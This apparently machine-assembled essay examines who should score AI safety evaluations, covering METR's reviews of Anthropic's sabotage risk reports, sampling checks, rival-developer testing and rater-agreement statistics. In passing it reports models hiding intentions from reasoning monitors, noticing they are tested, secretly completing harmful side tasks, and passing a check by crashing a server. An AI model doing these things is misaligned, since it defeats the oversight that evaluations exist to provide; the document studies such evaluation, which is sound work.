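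Developer scoring is no safer in this respect, since a developer can run its own test every day while training the model. Training towards a grader is also harmless if a model can score well on the test only by being safe.

### Capture by the companies being graded

A central grader may come to serve the companies it grades. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

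In that case, having several graders was part of the problem, because banks could shop among them. More graders protect against capture only if somebody other than the company assigns them. A single central body prevents companies from shopping for a grader, but a company that gains influence over it can affect every score in the industry.

Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer that could inspect the auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. They model it on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Because a single overseer would be a target for capture, they want several governments to have a say in appointing its board and many of its members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

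## The case for developer scoring with independent checks

The middle position is that developers should run and score their own tests while outsiders look for mistakes. This arrangement needs fewer outside graders than central scoring, since reading a few hundred transcripts takes less work than building and running a whole test. But outsiders who only check results can find just some kinds of mistake, depending on how they check. They can review the developer's written argument, re-score some of its transcripts or rerun the test. A rival developer can also bring its own tests.

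### Deciding what a developer may do itself

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to divide evaluation work between companies, governments and other outsiders. The memo is about who should design a test, not who should score it, but much of its reasoning also applies to scoring.

They first ask which organisations are capable. An organisation needs expertise in the risk and the testing method, enough money and enough access to the model. It also needs security clearance if the work involves classified information. They then ask which of those organisations is most suitable. Speed matters, especially for an urgent risk that nobody has a good test for. Independence matters more as the possible harm grows. If a capable organisation's interests conflict with the public's, they ask whether a public body could tell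 if the evaluation didn't work, and how long that would take.

For example, they would have government bodies develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because that work may need classified information and deep access to the model. They would have governments fund several outside groups to study how much a model helps people with unclassified biology. They might also require companies to develop some tests, if others can verify them.

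A company can score a test itself if somebody else would notice a wrong score. A coding task with an automatic check meets that condition because anyone with the files can run the check again. A company's judgement that its model can't yet replace a researcher is much harder to verify.

### Reviewing the written argument

In this kind of check, the developer writes a report arguing that its model is safe enough and shares a draft and some of the evidence with outside reviewers. The reviewers pick out the claims that the conclusion depends on, ask questions and judge how well the evidence supports each claim. The developer can revise the report before the reviewers publish their review. Reviewers can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, missing evidence or a misleading summary of the results, but they are unlikely to catch wrong scores unless they also read the transcripts.

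METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from the company's alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy.

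METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR wanted to test the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was low. However, Anthropic had helped to rule out a dramatic jump in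 ability by estimating how much effective computing power had grown between models, and METR couldn't directly verify those estimates.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. They again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they had two major objections. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour less reassuring. Anthropic also had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

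Some of Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or soften its objections, and the public has to take those answers on trust. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on whether the model could secretly carry out a harmful side task, and said the published results probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

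The May review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was the most critical. It examines the claim that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

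The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent would have had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1 percent, so sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low.

Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Three thought the replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

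METR also thought the survey's wording could have nudged people towards low answers, because a table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials with software developers.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. AI could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating research if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but that Anthropic needed to argue for it.

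METR therefore found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. So the reviewers could identify gaps in the argument, but they needed other evidence to judge whether the conclusion was true. Evidence from public use exists only after a release, so it cannot help a company decide whether to release a model.

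### Re-scoring a random sample

Outsiders can check the developer's scores by re-scoring some of the transcripts. The developer first gives them a complete list of runs and scores, which it may not change afterwards. The checkers draw a random sample from the list, read the full transcripts and score them without seeing the developer's verdicts. This can reveal runs where the developer's grader missed something, misapplied the rubric or let cheating pass, but not whether a better harness would have raised the scores. Checkers who use the developer's rubric will probably repeat any mistake in it.

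A fairly small sample can reveal common errors. Suppose the developer has scored 2 percent of its transcripts wrongly. The chance that 150 random transcripts contain at least one error is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent.

A random sample with no errors also limits how high the error rate can plausibly be. If 1 percent of the scores were wrong, 300 random transcripts would contain no errors only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Checkers who find no errors in 300 can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is nearly the same whether the test had 5,000 runs or 500,000.

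These figures assume that the checkers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding an error in 150 transcripts falls to about 78 percent, and finding none in 300 rules out only error rates above about 2 percent.

If the developer picks the sample, the calculation is invalid, because the developer can pick 300 correct transcripts no matter how many others are wrong. Selection can also be biased without bad intent. After its survey, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a high risk. This could correct answers that were too high, but it couldn't reveal that other people's answers were too low.

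Leaving runs off the list has a similar effect. During the March review, Anthropic told METR that an automated scan of its training tasks for bad incentives had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Anthropic staff did a basic check, and the missing tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's uncertainty. Checkers who re-score transcripts would need to ask whether any runs the developer has thrown out are more worrying than the ones it kept.

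Random sampling can also fail when a few runs decide the result. Suppose a test has 10,000 runs, but whether the model crosses a danger threshold depends on 20 attempts at the hardest tasks. The developer has wrongly marked four of those attempts as failures, and with the right scores the model would have crossed the threshold. A random sample of 300 covers 3 percent of all runs, so the chance that it includes at least one of the four is only

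1 − 0.97^4 ≈ 11 percent.

The checkers would usually find nothing and report an error rate below 1 percent. They would be right, since four errors in 10,000 is 0.04 percent, but the developer's verdict on the threshold would still be wrong. To avoid this, the checkers should re-score all 20 deciding attempts and a random sample of the rest. That adds very little work, but the developer has to say in advance how it will turn scores into a verdict, so that the checkers know which attempts matter.

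### Rerunning the test

Re-scoring can't reveal that a developer ran a test five times and reported only the most convenient result. Outsiders have to run the test again to detect that, using the same version of the model and the same tasks, tools and budget. They can also check whether the published transcripts are typical of the model. If they then improve the harness and the score jumps, they have also shown that the developer's elicitation was weak.

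A different score doesn't always mean that the developer did something wrong. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of completing each of 100 tasks. Two honest runs of the test could easily differ by as much as 14 points through luck alone, because the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 7 percentage points,

and 95 percent of differences fall within about two standard deviations. Checkers would need more tasks, or several attempts at each, to detect a smaller distortion.

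An exact rerun also repeats any flaw in the test. If GPT-4o crashed the server with random data again, the automatic check would still pass it. Outsiders can avoid this by using their own test material, but it may not fit the developer's system. In 2025 METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of transcripts of AI misbehaviour. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the monitors were designed to detect different kinds of behaviour.

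### Testing by a rival developer

A rival developer has the money and expertise to run difficult tests, and it doesn't depend on the other company for income. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August.

OpenAI's tests included jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each and scored the answers with an autograder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But after having people read a large selection of the errors, OpenAI (2025) concluded that the autograder's mistakes explained most of the difference.

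The autograder often missed refusals that weren't blunt. In one example, a landlord who wanted to keep out families, old people and disabled people asked what to tell applicants instead of saying so. The autograder passed Sonnet 4, which refused and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, but failed Opus 4, which went straight to the lawful criteria. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models.

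This is bias even if nobody at OpenAI wanted Claude to do badly. It also shows why checkers should sample each model's scores separately. In a test that covers six models equally, an overall error rate of 2 percent looks small, but if all the errors fall on one model, 12 percent of that model's scores are wrong.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with Anthropic's harness, which the company had built and optimised for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 percent of transcripts, almost certainly for this reason. In another test, the Claude models were much better at secretly carrying out a harmful task. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their infrastructure, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns. Being tested by a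 rival may therefore have made OpenAI's models look less dangerous than they were.

The grader in Anthropic's tests was a Claude model. Its input usually didn't identify the model it was scoring, which guards against favouritism based on the model's identity but not against a preference for answers written in a familiar style.

Neither company seems to have used the exercise to make the other look bad. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, and OpenAI published the correction that favoured Claude. But all the models were already on sale, and a company might score a rival more harshly if the results could delay a launch.

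The exercise was most useful for finding blind spots. OpenAI valued seeing its models in unusual situations that its own tests didn't cover, such as scenarios that might lead a model to report wrongdoing. But Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these take a lot of organising and require expertise with unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for others to use might work better on a large scale.

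### A developer that tries to game the check

METR raised the most serious objection to its own reviews when it announced the first one in October 2025. It had assumed that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

The later reviews do little to remove this worry. They are good evidence that outsiders can catch honest mistakes, but not that they can catch deception. METR found several mistakes because Anthropic supplied the evidence against itself. The company looked again at the training pressure, disclosed the problems with its side-task experiments and told METR about the employee who never gave a direct answer. A dishonest developer could have kept quiet each time. METR could discover the five high survey answers without Anthropic's private help only because Anthropic had published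 them in the document released with the model.

Anthropic could also have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews. It didn't, and it let METR announce that each review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block a whole review. METR has also begun assessing risks across several companies itself. The participating companies had no right to approve the publication of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

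The other checks make cheating harder. If checkers draw the sample, a developer that falsifies scores doesn't know which ones they will read. If checkers also re-score every deciding run, the developer can't safely hide a few false scores among those runs. It could still fake the transcripts or leave runs off the list, but a rerun might then give a noticeably different result. The developer could supply a weakened version of the model for the rerun, which outsiders could discover only after the release, by testing the public version.

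To guard against a dishonest developer, outside checkers need the complete logs, the harness and a way to confirm which model they are testing. That is close to the access they would have in an embedded assessment, so checking loses much of the saving that made it attractive. If the developer is honest, a review and a well-drawn sample will probably catch most of the mistakes that matter, as long as the test itself is sound.

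But an independent check happens only if someone orders it. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not.

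## What agreement between graders can and cannot show

One way to test whether outside graders are needed is to have them and the developer's graders score the same transcripts, then count how often they agree. Agreement measures how similar the graders are, and similar graders can make the same mistakes. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't by itself show that paying outsiders is a waste of money, nor does a low one show that a central body urgently needs to take over the scoring.

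### Agreement on a yes-or-no verdict

Suppose two graders read the same 100 transcripts and flag the ones in which a model cheated. Both flag the same 2 transcripts, each flags 5 more that the other clears, and both clear the remaining 88. They agree on 90 percent of the transcripts, which is only slightly more than they would by chance. Each grader flags 7 percent, and two graders who flagged 7 percent at random would agree on about 87 percent, because they would both flag 0.07 × 0.07 of the transcripts and both clear 0.93 × 0.93.

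Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", but McHugh, who wrote a guide to these statistics for medical researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. The raw counts support the low figure, since the graders agreed on only 2 of the 12 transcripts that either flagged.

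Kappa also depends heavily on how common cheating is. Suppose both graders flag 45 transcripts, each flags 5 that the other clears, and both clear 45. They again disagree on 10 transcripts, but chance agreement is now 50 percent and kappa is 0.80. If instead each grader flags only 5 transcripts, all of which the other clears, and both clear the remaining 90, kappa is slightly negative despite 90 percent agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases.

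Critics argue that kappa is too harsh on rare categories. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the objection that the formula treats graders as if they were always guessing. A trained grader who clears an honest transcript usually isn't guessing, so two such graders deserve some credit for agreeing. McHugh recommends reporting both kappa and the percentage agreement. For something as rare as cheating, publishing all four counts would be better still.

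By McHugh's formula, the 95 percent interval around the kappa of 0.23 runs from about −0.22 to 0.68, so a hundred transcripts are too few to tell whether these graders agree poorly or fairly well.

### Agreement on a numerical score

For scores on a scale, testers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores (the standard deviation squared) that comes from differences in the work rather than from the graders or random error.

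Suppose graders rate the safety of a model's answers from 0 to 100. The answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so their variance is 100. Some graders are stricter than others, with a standard deviation of 4 and a variance of 16. The remaining disagreement, which includes random error and differences of opinion about particular answers, has a standard deviation of 5 and a variance of 25. There are two versions of the ICC for a single grader:

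ICC for consistency = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80

ICC for absolute agreement = 100 / (100 + 16 + 25) ≈ 0.71.

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation coefficient doesn't count differences in severity. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains it as the degree to which one grader's score equals another's plus a constant. If one grader gives every answer 10 points more than a colleague does, the two are perfectly consistent even though they never give an answer the same score.

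Koo and Li also warn that a low ICC may only mean that the work varied little. If the true scores above had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the same graders would have a consistency of 0.50. A developer can therefore easily make its graders look better than they are by filling the agreement test with answers that are obviously excellent or obviously terrible. The ICC will rise even though the graders are no better at judging doubtful cases.

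Averaging several graders makes the score more reliable. If r is the ICC for one grader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k graders:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If one grader's scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of nine has 0.90. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) say in *Intraclass correlations* that the right form of the ICC depends partly on how people will use the scores. A developer that tests a panel of nine graders and then has one person score the real evaluation should report 0.50, because 0.90 is the reliability of the panel's average.

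### Errors that averaging does not remove

The Spearman-Brown formula treats whatever the graders have in common as the truth. To see why this matters, split each grader's score into the true score, a bias b that all the graders share, and a random error with standard deviation σ that belongs to that grader alone. When k graders average their scores, the typical error of the result is

√(b² + σ²/k).

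If graders share a bias of 5 points and each has a random error of 6, a single grader's score is typically off by about 7.8 points. Averaging the scores of nine graders reduces the error to 5.4, and averaging a thousand would still leave it at about 5.

In-house graders can therefore agree almost perfectly and all be lenient. Suppose five answers deserve safety scores of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. One employee gives them 30, 45, 61, 75 and 90, and another gives them 31, 45, 60, 75 and 91. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is above 0.99 whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, yet both employees are about 10 points too generous. Adding 10 points to every score raises the average without changing the variances used to calculate the ICC, so the ICC cannot reveal the leniency. Both employees could be lenient simply because they learned the rubric from the same manager, who resolves every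 doubtful case in favor of the higher score.

Two groups of graders can also each be reliable without agreeing as closely with each other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six language models score the same 150 items. Each panel was highly reliable on its own, but the two panels agreed less with each other. Their agreement was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on a scale from 0 to 10.

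Graders can also share errors on particular items without leaning in one direction overall. If the average correlation between the errors of n graders is ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language-model judges, made from five models with two prompts each, and found an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula, the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

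Unanimous votes are less convincing for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they matched that majority 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be expected to match it 99.99 percent of the time when they agreed.

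Autograders from rival companies can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, more than twice that of the weaker judges. The correlations were even higher in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), at 0.94 or more for juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model. More sophisticated ways of combining votes helped little in Kohli's test, even with access to the correct answers. The better models were still more accurate, so a central body has a good reason to use them, but it shouldn't count their agreement as three separate confirmations.

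Adding more graders of the same kind does not help testers detect a shared error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples with known answers. A tester could mix in transcripts that investigators have already examined closely, such as the run in which GPT-4o crashed the server with random data, and count how many each grader gets right.

### When each developer uses its own graders

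In the earlier example of two equally capable models, the published scores differed by 10 points because only one developer counted cheated tasks. The graders within each team could still have agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1, because they all followed their own company's rule.

The same thing happens with smaller differences in severity. Write a developer's published score as T + s + e, where T is the score the system deserves, s is how generous that developer's graders are, and e is the random error left after averaging over all the test items. The gap between developers A and B is then

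(T_A − T_B) + (s_A − s_B) + (e_A − e_B).

More items make the e terms smaller. They do nothing to the s terms, because a generous team is generous on every item. If the severity of grading teams has a standard deviation of 4 points and the two teams are unrelated, the standard deviation of s_A − s_B is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

If graders' severity follows a bell curve, differences in severity alone would put the scores of two equally good systems more than 5 points apart about 38 percent of the time.

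Someone who sees only the published scores cannot correct for this, because each company's s is always added to its T, so the two effects are confounded. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) notes that at least two raters have to score each subject (here, each AI system) before anyone can separate differences between raters from differences between subjects. If a company's employees all share its reading of the rules, they count as one rater, so hiring more of them doesn't help.

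If the same graders score both systems, s_A and s_B are equal and cancel. The table shows the typical error in the gap when the random error on a single item has a standard deviation of 20 points and each system answers its own random sample of items.

| Items per system | Each developer uses its own team | One team scores both systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 0.9 points |
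| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 0.3 points |

The last column is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the team is equally severe with both systems. A grader may prefer one model's style, or a language model may favour its own answers. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, proposes a statistical model that estimates this favouritism separately from a grader's general severity. If favouritism varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points per system, it adds an error of about 2.1 points to the gap between the systems, and more items won't remove that either. Using the same graders for both systems still removes most of the original 5.7-point error.

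Partial overlap also helps. Suppose two graders with independent severities score each system, and we average their scores. If four different people do the grading, severity adds an error of 4 points to the gap between the systems. If one person scores both systems, the error falls to 2.8, and if both people do, it disappears. Ten Hove and colleagues give the general rule that differences between raters enter a comparison in proportion to how little the sets of raters overlap.

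Supporters of local scoring can reasonably reply that a difference in severity between two companies' teams can be measured and corrected. Both teams could score the same 100 reference transcripts, and an outsider could subtract the average difference between their scores. If each team has a random error of 5 points per transcript, this would estimate the difference in severity to within about 0.7 points. The companies could then keep scoring their own systems, and their results would be nearly as comparable as if one team had scored both. But this works only if each team is as generous with the reference transcripts as with its own company's model, and a team with a stake in the result has a reason to score its own company's model more generously.

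### Rankings and thresholds

A common grader makes comparisons fairer even when that grader is biased. It doesn't make the individual scores right.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a success counts against the model, so a lenient grader misses successes. Suppose one model truly succeeds at 24 percent of the tasks and another at 12 percent, and a central grader misses a quarter of each model's successes. The published rates will be 18 and 9 percent. The ranking is correct, and the first model still looks twice as capable as the second. But if the safety limit is 20 percent, the first model has crossed it even though its published rate is below it. Any model with a true rate between 20 and about 26.7 percent would also pass.

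*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* distinguishes consistency from absolute agreement among people who rate photographs. Consistency is what researchers need if they only want the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but if they want every face above a preset score, they need absolute agreement, because a generous panel would score too many faces above it. A high consistency ICC is therefore little evidence that a developer's graders can apply a threshold.

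Missed successes also make differences look smaller. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, work this out for trials in which doctors decide whether each patient had some event, such as a heart attack. If graders make errors at the same rates in both groups of patients, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by

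1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

When the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 15 percent, a real difference of 20 points appears as 14. In the hacking example, there are no false positives and the false-negative rate is 25 percent, so a real difference of 12 points appears as 9.

Errors in opposite directions can also hide each other. If the central grader misses a quarter of the successes but also counts 5 percent of the failures as successes, the 24 percent model scores about 22 percent. It now correctly fails, although the grader has made more mistakes than before.

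If testers know the error rates, they can correct the score. Dividing 18 percent by 0.75 recovers the true 24 percent. But they can learn those rates only from runs with known answers, not from agreement between graders who all use the same rubric. The argument for central scoring is therefore stronger for comparing companies than for deciding whether one model is too dangerous to release. For that decision, a company's own graders could be more accurate than a central body.

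### Choosing the scorer with the smaller error

Kahan and colleagues ask the same question about medical trials. A trial can use the doctor at the hospital (a site assessor) or an expert elsewhere who sees only the recording (a central assessor). Their rule is to choose whichever misclassifies less often, or the cheaper one if the two are about equal.

For AI scores, a natural rule is to prefer the scorer with the lower total error, which combines bias and random error. Suppose a developer's graders know the system well and have a random error of only 2 points, but a bias of 5 points in the company's favour. Their total error is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 points. An outside grader who understands the transcripts less well has a random error of 4 points and a bias of 1, for a total of about 4.1, and is the better choice. If the developer's bias were only 2 points, its total error would be about 2.8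 and it would be the better choice. The two are equally good when the developer's bias is about 3.6 points.

Under this rule, developers with a large enough bias aren't qualified to score their own model, even if they know it better than outside graders do. Independent graders who can't follow the transcripts aren't qualified either.

Kahan and colleagues assume that assessors make the same errors in both groups of patients, as they normally would if they didn't know who got the drug. AI developers cannot easily meet this assumption. A hospital in a trial usually treats patients from both groups, so a severe doctor is severe with both and the effect largely cancels out. A developer's graders score only their own company's model and know whose it is. A closer medical comparison would be a trial in which one hospital gave all its patients the drug and another gave all its patients the placebo.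 For comparisons between companies, the total error of local scoring must therefore include the 5.7 points from differences in severity.

When neither side's error rate is known, as is often the case, Kahan and colleagues suggest combining one site assessor with two central ones and taking the majority verdict. Suppose site assessors wrongly report an event in 20 percent of cases without one, and central assessors do so in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 4.6 percent of those cases, or 7.2 percent if the two rates are swapped. Both figures are lower than the better assessor's 10 percent.

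Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. Kahan and colleagues found in simulations that a single site assessor generally did best when site assessors were the more accurate group, and that using more than three assessors rarely helped much at the levels of agreement common in medicine. For AI tests, one company grader and two outsiders would be reasonable while error rates are unknown, as long as the company didn't teach the outsiders how to score.

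Having outsiders re-score only the runs that the developer has marked as dangerous can save money, but more dangerous runs will be missed. Kahan and colleagues advise against the medical equivalent, because a case then counts only if both assessors report it. If the developer misses 15 percent of the dangerous runs and the outsider misses 5 percent of those passed on, together they miss about 19 percent, assuming independent errors. The arrangement is also illogical, since it accepts the developer's judgment that a run is safe and checks only the judgment that a run is dangerous. A developer with a reason to be lenient is more likely to make mistakes in the runs it clears, which the outsider would never see. A better plan is for the developer to pass on every run that could possibly count as dangerous.

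### When local and central graders agree

When a developer's graders and an outside body score the same transcripts, close overall agreement can hide the disagreements that matter. Such agreement may therefore not be enough reason to let the developer do the scoring alone from then on.

Suppose outside graders count 24 successes in 100 attempts at dangerous tasks, and the developer's graders count 18 of those and no others. The two sides agree on 94 percent of the attempts, and kappa is 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect" on the same widely used scale. Yet if the limit is a 20 percent success rate, the outside graders would report that the model has crossed it and the developer would report that it hasn't.

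All six disagreements also favour the developer. If each were equally likely to go either way, all six would fall on the same side only about 3 percent of the time. This pattern doesn't prove that the developer is wrong, because the outsiders may be too strict, and someone would have to reread the six transcripts to find out. Anyone using an agreement test to decide whether to delegate should therefore look at the direction of the disagreements as well as their number, and check whether the disagreements would change the verdict.

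High agreement between independent graders and a developer's graders supports delegating scoring to the developer only if both sides scored a real evaluation whose result could have delayed a release. A developer's graders may score transcripts from an old model fairly when nothing depends on the result, but read doubtful cases more generously in the week before a launch, when a bad score would delay it. A trial run without stakes measures their skill and their understanding of the rubric, but the objection to developers scoring their own evaluations is about what graders do when the company stands to lose money.

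Each side would also have to finish scoring before seeing the other's scores. Otherwise the developer's graders could copy the outsiders, or the outsiders could defer to people who know the model better. Even then, the developer's graders may score carefully only because they know somebody will check them. A company that passes one test and never faces another has less reason to stay strict, so delegating scoring to the developer would be safer if outsiders kept re-scoring some runs without warning.

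### When they disagree

Low agreement shows that at least one side is wrong, but not which side. Central scoring may not fix the cause of the disagreement.

Sometimes the two sides differ only in how harshly they score. Dubois and colleagues give an example with simulated data in which a standard measure of agreement was below zero. After they removed each grader's tendency to score high or low, agreement rose substantially. Graders like these largely agree about which work is good, even though they give it different scores. Training with shared examples might be enough to bring their scores into line.

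In other cases the rubric doesn't settle the question. Graders may split over the GPT-4o run, for example, if the rubric doesn't say whether the named flaw has to cause the crash. Moving the decision to a central body would make the verdicts uniform, but they would depend on which graders the body happened to hire. The designers should first decide what the test is meant to measure and write that into the rubric. McHugh similarly recommends retraining the raters or redesigning the instrument when agreement in medical research is very poor.

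If the rubric is clear and graders still differ at random, a panel is the better remedy. If a single grader's scores have an ICC of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.80 for the average score of a panel of six. A developer could set up a panel as easily as a central body could, but only a panel shared by all companies would remove differences in how strictly each company's graders score. If a central body used one grader instead of a panel, that person's random errors would affect every company's scores.

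## How well graders of AI outputs agree in practice

In some fields, a single expert's scores of AI outputs have an intraclass correlation (ICC) well below 0.4. Two 2026 studies of medical advice from language models found an ICC of about 0.27, while three instructors who marked a command-line exam reached 0.95. Who should do the scoring depends partly on the kind of task, because a central body can remove only some causes of disagreement.

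### Experts working from a rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 of the replies, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. After spending 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on examples, they scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm.

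Across all factors, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269. It was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" (0.087), which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI. Agreement on harm was also poor, at 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall ICC only to 0.525.

Much of the disagreement came from different standards. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, and said in an interview that to score high, a reply had to remind users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A, who gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, only expected a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. With a pass mark of 3, A would pass every reply and C would fail at least 92 percent of them. Correcting for C's severity wouldn't help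 much, because C gave nearly every reply the same score.

The psychiatrists also disagreed more about some of the most dangerous topics. The mean absolute deviation in their scores was 0.598 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about ADHD. This difference is probably real but small, with a 95 percent interval from 0.02 to 0.26 points. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, although the deviation in their results was slightly higher, at 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

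The ICCs for harm may be low partly because the replies varied little. C's scores on the two harm factors averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so C must have given at least 73 percent of the replies the top score on each.

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, found almost the same overall reliability in diabetes care. Six senior UK clinicians rated 288 answers to patients' questions about their glucose readings, half written by a system that used GPT-5.1 and half by the clinicians themselves. Three clinicians rated each answer without knowing its source, and nobody rated their own. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.272 for one clinician and 0.529 for the mean of three.

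The clinicians agreed least about clinical accuracy, with a single-clinician ICC of 0.087, and most about empathy and actionability, at 0.324 each. This is surprising because accuracy sounds like the most objective of the qualities they rated. It may be because the AI and human answers differed less in accuracy (0.56 points) than in empathy (1.06 points), which left less real difference to agree on.

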